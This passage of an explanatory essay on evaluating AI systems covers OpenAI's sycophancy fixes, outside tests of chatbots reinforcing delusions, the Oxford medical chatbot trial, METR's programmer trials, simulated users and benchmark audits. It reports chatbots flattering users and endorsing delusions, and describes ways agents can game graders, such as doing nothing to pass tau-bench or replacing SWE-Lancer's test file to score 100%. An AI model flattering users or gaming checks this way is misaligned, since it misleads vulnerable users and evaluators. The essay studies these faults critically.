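OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test results were good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, test for sycophancy before launch, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

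By August 2025, when it released GPT-5, OpenAI was scoring answers for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the standard model scored 0.052 on a fixed set of test conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. That October, OpenAI added an evaluation for emotional reliance, the subject of the research it had left out of its launch process in April.

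Training on a sycophancy score could hide flattery instead of removing it, much as Google's penalty hid shortcuts, so tests by outsiders are especially useful. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and had newer models write replies at each point. GPT-4o showed behaviour linked to delusions, such as endorsing a false belief, in 50.3% of its replies, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Sycophancy fell less, from 35.5% to about 21%, roughly the level of GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o. Part of that fall may therefore have reversed an increase that OpenAI itself had caused.

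These are not rates for ordinary use, because the researchers chose harmful conversations and another AI model judged the replies, but they are still useful for comparing models. Moore and colleagues also found that longer conversations remain a problem. When they added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

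Other outside tests found improvement. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), GPT-5.5 went along with a user's delusions in fewer than 5% of its turns, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Digital Trends mentions two more studies, in which GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-4o or were less likely to reinforce delusions. Milder flattery is harder to rule out. In September 2026 a journalist ran informal tests for TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless*. ChatGPT agreed only "with part of" the claim that social media has made people happier. When the journalist claimed the opposite in a new conversation, it answered, "Broadly, yes."

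OpenAI has learned to train a less sycophantic model. It is harder to tell whether its testers could now stop a launch because something felt off, since that would only become clear if they again disagreed with good scores. In August 2025 the company moved the Model Behavior team into its larger Post Training group. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said this would bring work on personality closer to core model development, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025). The move should help the team prevent problems during training. But the team now reports to the person in charge of the models it may need to criticise, which could make it harder to object to a launch.

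OpenAI was also soon tempted to rely on users' approval again. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that in December Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between two answers. Those votes have much the same weakness as thumbs-up ratings. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, both released later, still did much better than GPT-4o or the open models in the outside tests, so OpenAI seems to have avoided repeating the mistake on the same scale.

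## Trials with real users: medical advice and programming

OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 measured whether people liked the new ChatGPT, not whether they went to hospital when they should have or finished their work sooner. Researchers at Oxford and at METR, a Californian non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, measured such outcomes in experiments. In both, people with AI did much worse than benchmarks or experts would have suggested, and on one important measure they did worse than people without it.

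### The Oxford medical trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being ill. Each participant read one or two scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening brain haemorrhage. They then chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that they based this choice on.

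Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have. A participant's answer counted as correct if at least one condition they named was on the doctors' combined list.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a Cohere model that searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. This was a sensible comparison because someone with a worrying headache and no chatbot would probably look up their symptoms. A control group with no help might have made the chatbots seem useful even if they were no better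 than a web search.

Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better than the chatbot users, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so. Bean and colleagues say in their abstract only that the chatbot users did no better than the control group.

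People chose the right course of action about 43% of the time overall, and using a chatbot made no significant difference. The models alone averaged 56.3%, so someone who followed a model's advice exactly would still often have chosen the wrong level of care.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users, because it did not penalise wrong guesses and so favoured long lists. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. They also weren't ill, and earned £2.25 each. A person in real pain might describe their symptoms more carefully, or might panic and leave out more. But these problems don't explain why the control group did better, since it had the same scenarios, scoring and pay.

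### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where the right answers disappeared.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% of cases when they worked alone. Fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included one. So out of every 100 cases, the models failed to mention a relevant condition in about 26 that they would have gotten right alone, and users left one out in at least 34 more after the model had mentioned it.

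Many answers were never mentioned because users didn't describe the whole problem. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia" in a user's message, which had little to do with the illness. Another recommended the Australian emergency number to someone in Britain. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

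Users then had to choose among the model's suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that users put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the model's list at random. A person without medical training may have no good way to choose if a chatbot says that a headache could be a migraine, stress or bleeding on the brain. One participant trusted the answer because the AI "seemed pretty confident".

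These two losses call for different remedies. A chatbot that asks better questions could recover some of what users leave out, and Google has tested this. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a medical chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four questioned the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were about 28% more accurate on average. It made no significant difference whether the chatbot used a doctor's standard questions or made up its own.

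This suggests that developers can fairly easily give a chatbot interviewing skills. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of up to five diagnoses, not what the user concluded from it. In the Oxford trial, people lost even more right answers after the model had given them, and a better interview may not reduce that loss.

Medical knowledge seems to help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a chatbot chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which symptoms to mention and can recognise a plausible diagnosis. The trial used only a few cases from one specialty, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But it shows that the Oxford result doesn't apply to everyone who uses a medical chatbot.

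### When a simulated user is good enough

Recruiting people is slow, so developers often have a second AI model play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this too, telling GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. They gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three chatbots, in 300 conversations in total.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their answers also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none of them did.

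The simulated patients' scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios people found hard. Had they been a good one, a developer could have used them to decide which illnesses to work on, even if the scores were too high. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another at choosing the course of action, people scored only two to three points higher on average. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores were unrelated.

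Exam scores were no better at predicting how well users would do. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same illnesses from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, and found cases where a model scored above 80% on the questions but its users scored below 20% in the trial. MedQA may have good construct validity as a test of medical knowledge, but the users' low scores were not due to a lack of medical knowledge in the models.

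GPT-4o is an old model, and a better one might play a more realistic patient. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 31 simulators, some newer than GPT-4o, on a customer-service benchmark in which a user asks an AI agent to change a flight or return a purchase. They also had 451 people play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent.

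To compare the two, the researchers counted how often each did certain things, such as sending a very short message. If $M$ is the simulator's rate and $H$ is the human rate, the score for that behaviour is

$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

which is 100 if the rates are equal. For example, 29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 7. Zhou and colleagues averaged scores like this with measures of whether the simulator's success rate and its ratings of the agent matched those of people. The best simulator got 76.0 overall, while groups of people compared with one another got 92.7.

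Most of the differences made the agent's tasks easier. A simulated customer might give a full name, email address, order number and date in the opening message, whereas a real one might only ask for help with a return. Simulated customers were also more polite and complained less when something went wrong. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

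More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When the researchers told a simulator to behave more like the people in their study, it became more realistic in some ways, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Other kinds of simulation have had similar trouble. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), AI models took the place of people rating the accuracy of political headlines. Some models reproduced the direction of the human results, but others exaggerated or distorted the size of the effects.

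Simulated users are still useful if a developer remembers that they are easier to serve than real ones. If an agent books the wrong flight for a simulated user who has supplied every detail, it will probably do the same to a real passenger. Once the developer has checked that the simulator followed its instructions, they can fix the fault without recruiting anyone. The developer learns much less when the agent succeeds. Zhou and colleagues recommend first comparing many agents with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. That seems right for customer service but would be reckless for a medical chatbot, because the simulated patients gave no indication of which illnesses real people would fail to recognise.

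OpenAI now replays real conversations before a release. This is a useful compromise because a real person wrote every message, but it can't show what that person would have done with the new answer.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

For METR's first trial, which measured speed, Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who worked on large open-source projects (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The programmers had contributed to their project for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

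Each developer listed real jobs they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that job. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, but they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor. Together, the developers completed 246 jobs, which took about two hours each.

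It was important to define the tasks before the coin toss. Earlier studies in real workplaces had counted lines of code or the number of changes programmers submitted, and had found gains of 14% to 51%. AI can increase those numbers without getting more done, for instance by writing forty lines where ten would do. METR instead compared the time that tasks took:

$$S=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}}-1$$

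A negative $S$ means that AI saved time. The raw averages gave a slowdown of 34%, but the tasks that got AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. After adjusting for this, METR found that tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. A job that would have taken two hours without AI took about two hours and 23 minutes with it, while the developer believed it had taken about an hour and 36 minutes. Experts in economics predicted a 39% cut and experts in machine learning predicted 38%, so both groups were less accurate than the developers.

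The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take long, but they were wrong about how AI affected those times.

To look for an explanation, METR's researchers labelled 143 hours of the developers' screen recordings, noting what each developer was doing to within about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's work or doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have wrongly thought it took less time too.

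The setting was hard for AI, because the developers knew their projects extremely well and much of what they knew was not written down. Becker and colleagues warn that someone starting a small project, or working on unfamiliar code, might have gained a lot. The size of the slowdown is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers' misjudgement is better established, because even if the true slowdown was only 2%, they overestimated AI's benefit by about 22 percentage points.

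### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and the new developers 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the true speed-up, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI.

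Some developers refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks that were assigned by coin toss to be done without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take four hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. Using AI on all ten would save ten hours out of 40, or 25%. If the developer submits only the five jobs that AI doesn't help with, the trial will find no speed-up.

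The first trial had some of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. METR may then have made the problem worse by cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers also now worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long any one task had taken.

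The refusals are some evidence that AI had become a great help, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. They show that the developers liked working with AI, but that alone doesn't establish how much time it saved, because the developers in the first trial also thought they were working faster when they were working slower.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates an overall speed-up of 6% in METR's data, which would be a minor convenience. The estimate rises to 20%, or a day saved each week, after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers under assumptions that deliberately favour a large effect.

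### Do newer models change the results?

The most obvious objection to both trials is that they tested old models. The Oxford researchers finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, although a preliminary version came out in 2025. METR published only a month after its first trial ended, but the participant who wrote about it already thought that newer models needed far less guidance and that citing the result three months later would be a mistake.

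For programming, the objection is largely right. The slowdown of 19% is almost certainly out of date, and later evidence mostly points to a speedup. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times, comparing those that had just started with those that had not yet. Programmers became more productive, but the companies' output grew by less than this would suggest. When programmers used AI agents, their colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for changes. METR's trials would partly miss this extra work, because they counted the developer's time but not the reviewer's.

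Surveys give much larger numbers. In early 2026 METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including programmers and researchers, how AI had affected their work. The median respondent said it had made them three times as fast, but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. METR also looked at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

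By November 2026 METR had designed a study that didn't require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all the participants had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Since everyone did the same task, nobody could hold back the tasks best suited to AI. But the pilot covered only one task and didn't measure how either group would have done without AI.

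The objection is weaker for medicine. The 2024 models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they worked alone, so more medical knowledge could hardly have raised that figure. To help users more, newer models would have to question them better and give clearer advice. They may well do so, but no published trial seems to have repeated the Oxford experiment with a 2026 model. Google's study of Fitbit users ran until April 2026, but the version that let users lead used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was old by then. In China, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* compared DeepSeek with a search engine among 6,360 people. It ended in July 2025, but the university does not appear to have published the results.

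A test without users gives some reason for caution about newer products. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examines the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 cases written by doctors. In emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough 52% of the time. No user could have left out a symptom, so the system was at fault.

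One trial with a 2026 model did look at what people do after they receive advice, though the advice was not about health. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), the 572 people in the final sample decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed it first with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to a person's, but neither kind changed what they did with the money. This shows that users can like a current model's advice without acting any differently. It doesn't show that the advice failed, because there is no right amount to give.

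### What a trial takes

The Oxford trial was cheap for its size. Paying participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900, not counting recruitment fees or the time of seven doctors. Collecting the data took less than eight weeks. METR's first trial was far smaller, but METR paid its experts about $74,000, at $150 an hour for nearly 500 hours. Computing is often the cheapest part of a trial. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial with more than 9,000 patient visits, the AI model cost about four cents per patient.

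A lab could also run a much smaller trial before a launch. If 50 people each had one conversation with a medical chatbot and 34% of them named a relevant condition, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. That is far too imprecise to compare the chatbot with a web search, but precise enough to show that users did much worse than the 95% the model scored on its own. Paying 50 people at the Oxford rate would cost little more than £100. Because a lab can test a model before releasing it, the results need not be out of date.

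Knowing what to measure is the harder requirement. Deciding that the control group should use the internet and asking the programmers for forecasts before each coin toss were both behavioural research. After three small pilots, the Oxford team rewrote the scenarios to address the participant as "you". Its researchers also had to read conversations to learn that people were leaving out symptoms and ignoring good suggestions. METR discovered what was wrong with its second trial largely by asking developers which tasks they had held back. The recorded times alone would have suggested a modest speed-up.

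The doctors supplied a different kind of expertise, since neither a psychologist nor a programmer could have said which scenarios needed an ambulance.

Engineers had to connect the chat interface to three companies' models and keep it running. When GPT-4o and Llama 3 stopped responding in time, the Oxford team had to replace 98 participants, and a software error put another 13 people in more than one group. As a result, the researchers changed their preregistered rule for when to stop collecting data, keeping 600 responses in each group but letting the number of people vary. They could do this safely because they knew which parts of the design the comparison depended on.

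## What audits of AI benchmarks found

Few models go through a trial like Oxford's before release. Developers rely much more on benchmarks, which are cheaper to run. Audits of benchmarks only partly support the claim that engineers build tests that generalise poorly, which is one argument for involving researchers in evaluation. The reasoning is that engineers check whether a system works without asking whether the test resembles real work. Many tests don't resemble anyone's job, but researchers built a lot of those, and a good engineer should have caught some of the worst faults.

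### Single orders and linked orders

Microsoft Design comes close to making the argument about engineers in *The missing seat at the frontier team table*. It says AI product teams usually list engineers, data scientists and designers as members, and assume one of these will cover user research.

Its main example is an AI agent that warns staff about problems with sales orders. The first test scenarios assumed that each problem affected one order, which was convenient for testing but rare in practice. User researchers found that people usually handle several linked orders, so a change to one can affect approvals and other later work.

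Microsoft Design introduces this case with the word "Imagine" and gives no figures, so it may be hypothetical. Some invented numbers show how much such an omission could matter. Suppose the agent succeeds with 90% of single orders and 50% of linked ones, and 80% of real work involves linked orders. Its success rate in use is

$$0.2\times 90\%+0.8\times 50\%=58\%$$

although the benchmark score is 90%. A perfect grader would not reveal the difference, because the agent really did handle 90% of the test orders correctly. A bigger test wouldn't help either. Ten thousand single orders would only make the company more confident in the 90%.

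More generally, suppose the test leaves out kinds of work that make up a share $p$ of real work. If the agent's success rate is $a$ on the kinds tested and $b$ on the rest, the test overstates success by $p(a-b)$, which is 32 percentage points here. The omission is harmless if linked orders are rare, or if the agent handles them as well as other orders. To find out how common they are, someone has to watch people work or ask them about it. User researchers are trained to do this, but an engineer who spent a day with the sales staff would probably notice too.

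Microsoft Design also describes a chatbot team that aimed for longer sessions. Interviews and observation showed that people stayed longer because they were confused and kept rephrasing their questions. The team switched to measuring whether people completed their task, and repeated questions fell by nearly a third within two short development cycles. This example is better evidence because it seems to describe a real product, but Microsoft Design doesn't name the product and is arguing for hiring user researchers.

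### The review of 445 benchmarks

A larger sample gives a better idea of how common such problems are. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. (Andrew Bean also led the Oxford medical trial.)

The review started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, then removed papers that did not test a language model's abilities, did not introduce a benchmark, or needed audio or video. Twenty-nine experts checked the remaining 522 by hand.

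For each of the 445 papers the team kept, one expert answered questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the paper's conclusions. A second expert sorted the answers into standard categories. The team reviewed 46 papers twice, and the average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages are a bit rough, since other reviewers would have classified some papers differently.

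Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability or behaviour their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", which people understand in many ways. About 37% of all the benchmarks therefore used a contested definition, and 22% had none. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critical paper about AI evaluation, cites these findings and calls many benchmarks "largely useless". That goes too far, because a contested definition can still be clear. If a benchmark defines harmlessness as refusing to help with any of 50 listed crimes, people who prefer a broader definition still know what the score means. A missing definition is worse, since readers have to guess what was measured.

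Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones, such as questions about a fictional conversation. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the tasks came from datasets that happened to be easily available. Such tasks can misrepresent the skill being tested. For example, some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American maths competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model could do well on them and still fail with larger numbers.

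Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or gave any estimate of uncertainty when they compared models. A score of 70% on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so another model's score of 73% may be higher only by chance.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, and they apply them to GSM8k, the set of maths word problems, as an example.

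| Recommendation | How GSM8k does |
|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | Well, though the problems test reading as well as logic |
| Measure only that | Partly, because a slip in arithmetic can hide good reasoning |
| Choose representative tasks | Well, though reworded versions of the problems would help |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Not a concern, because the creators wrote new problems |
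| Prepare for models that have trained on the questions | Poorly, because it keeps no secret questions in reserve |
| Use statistics to compare models | Well, with several runs and a measure of how much they vary |
| Analyse the models' errors | Not at all, though other researchers did so later |
| Justify the test's validity | Partly, with too little on how maths problems relate to reasoning in general |

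They still consider GSM8k generally valid as a test of school maths, so a benchmark can miss several of these targets and remain useful.

The conferences in the review mainly publish researchers' work, so researchers evidently often leave out definitions and statistics. The review can't show whether engineers build worse tests, because Bean and colleagues did not classify benchmarks by their builders' jobs and left out those that companies released without peer review, where one would expect more engineers' work.

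### Measuring validity from the scores

One can look for evidence of a benchmark's validity in its scores, rather than in what its creators wrote about it. Psychologists expect two tests of the same ability to rank people in a similar order (convergent validity) and tests of different abilities to agree less (discriminant validity). If a maths benchmark agrees with a history benchmark as closely as with another maths benchmark, it may not be measuring anything specific to maths.

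Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to turn this idea into a formal measurement. The data were the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles such as detecting sarcasm or keeping track of shuffled objects. The standard method assumes that a few hidden abilities explain most of the scores:

$$x=Lf+e$$

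Here $x$ is a model's list of scores, $f$ is its list of abilities, $L$ records how much each task draws on each ability, and $e$ is the error specific to each task. For instance, the sarcasm task might draw heavily on language ability and hardly at all on arithmetic. The software infers the abilities from which scores rise and fall together.

The difficulty is that large models do better at almost everything. When Kearns used the standard method, one ability accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common, and Kearns suspected that it was mostly a stand-in for size. Kearns therefore let the abilities depend on the number of parameters, $n$:

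$$f=w\log n+\varepsilon$$

where $w$ is how strongly each ability grows with size and $\varepsilon$ is whatever size doesn't explain. The new version also let scores rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. It found two abilities of similar importance, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the common variation, and a third that accounted for 14%.

Kearns concludes that the single general ability was an illusion caused by size. But Kearns also tried the S-shaped curve without adjusting for size, and the three shares barely changed, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve seems to have broken up the dominant ability, and adjusting for size made little difference.

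Kearns then tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a new task by leaving out one task at a time, estimating abilities from the other 18, and predicting how the top fifth of models would do on the missing one. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the best earlier method. The improvement was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. The method is promising, but a lab couldn't yet rely on it to certify a benchmark.

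In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on a wider range of tests. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. They had to drop eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because of problems with the answer format.

Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks were about as similar to rankings on knowledge benchmarks as to one another, so the two labels may not refer to separate abilities. Safety benchmarks that shared a label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often ranked the models quite differently. The scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than the label did. In particular, benchmarks that used another AI model as the judge tended to produce similar rankings, whatever they were supposed to measure.

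The bias benchmark BBQ asks questions such as whether Maria or John is strong, when the text says only that they go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that is bad at reasoning. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. A company that improved its model's reasoning could therefore appear to have reduced the model's bias.

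Poor agreement between tests doesn't prove that either one is bad. A model could treat men and women equally and still be biased against a nationality, so a sound test of gender bias would disagree with a sound test of nationality bias.

Agreement between benchmarks can also mislead, because they may all leave out the same thing. If eight companies tested their agents on single orders, the eight benchmarks might agree perfectly and all overstate how well the agents would do at work. One remedy is to compare benchmarks with something outside them. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) propose matching exam questions with real patients' records to see whether a model's accuracy on the exam predicts its accuracy on the patients. In their first experiments with hospital data, they found significant gaps in popular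 benchmarks. This method would probably still miss what went wrong in the Oxford trial, because clinical staff write the records and patients describe their symptoms differently.

### Graders that reward doing nothing

All these methods assume that the scores are right. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) checked ten popular benchmarks against the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list the paper introduced of faults to look for in tests of AI agents. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant ability, or fail despite having it. Seven had graders that could mark a failure as a success or the reverse. All ten had weaknesses in how their creators reported the results.

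τ-bench tests AI agents on customer service tasks for an airline or a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. For these requests, the grader checks that the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent running GPT-4o.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected file. The agent could replace the file's contents without the password, so it could swap in a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. KernelBench tests AI-written programs for graphics chips by running them on random numbers. It always arranged the numbers the same way, so faulty programs passed, and the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

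Faults in a benchmark can also make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld, which tests whether an agent can use a computer, relied on live websites for some of its tasks. Changes to those websites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the web-browser section, and the benchmark understated one agent's success there by 28 points.

These errors are about as large as the 32 points in the invented case of the linked orders, so faulty graders can matter as much as unrealistic tasks. KernelBench came from Stanford, OSWorld mainly from the University of Hong Kong, τ-bench from the start-up Sierra, and SWE-Lancer from OpenAI, so university researchers can make engineering mistakes too. An experienced software tester would probably have varied the arrangement of the numbers in KernelBench, because testers routinely look for unusual inputs.

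People who know about these faults can still make them. The group that wrote the checklist had also built CVE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can attack websites. In one kind of attack, the agent tells a database to pause if a guess is correct, and learns the answer from the delay. The grader checked the database's log for the pause command, but not whether the pause had happened. An agent could therefore pass by putting the command anywhere, which inflated the success rate by 32.5%. The group found the mistake when it went through its own checklist.

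Some of these faults are also hard to classify as engineering or research. The program that graded τ-bench did what its authors intended, but they were wrong to treat an unchanged database as evidence that the agent understood the airline's rules, which is a failure of construct validity.

### The coding benchmark that OpenAI repaired and then dropped

Careful engineers can still approve a faulty test. SWE-bench, created mainly by Princeton researchers in 2023, asks a model to fix real bugs reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A fix succeeds if it passes tests that the model cannot see. Some of the problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers independently examining each one. OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress.

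Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. The problems that o3 solved consistently may also have had flaws.

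The most common flaw was overly strict tests. One problem involves changing a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function another name. Other tests covered more than the description did. In one case, they checked fixes for three bugs, although the description mentioned only one.

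The models' training data also included some of the answers. Every model that OpenAI examined could reproduce details of certain problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of a problem's description and official fix from its identification number alone. Memorization made the strict tests even more misleading, because a model that had memorized the official fix could use the name the tests required. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

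If the 82 flawed problems were impossible without such knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%. A model at 80.9% would then be close to the limit, and further gains could easily reflect better memory instead of better programming. Some tests were also too lenient. According to earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite, agents could pass about 5% of the problems with a wrong fix.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, this harder benchmark from Scale AI has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents working with a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249.

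The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Either the tests were too lenient, or the models guessed or remembered what the tests required.

OpenAI has a convincing explanation for why both benchmarks went wrong. Programmers wrote the original tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues. The tests suited that purpose but were never meant to judge every possible solution by someone who had not seen the discussion. The benchmark builders reused them because thousands were available, which is the kind of convenience that Bean and colleagues warn about.

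OpenAI now wants experienced software developers to build benchmarks specifically for testing models. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that engineers build tests that generalise poorly. But software developers are also the experts on the work that a coding benchmark tests, so the recommendation doesn't imply that they should write benchmarks for nursing or sales.

### Does the builder's profession matter?

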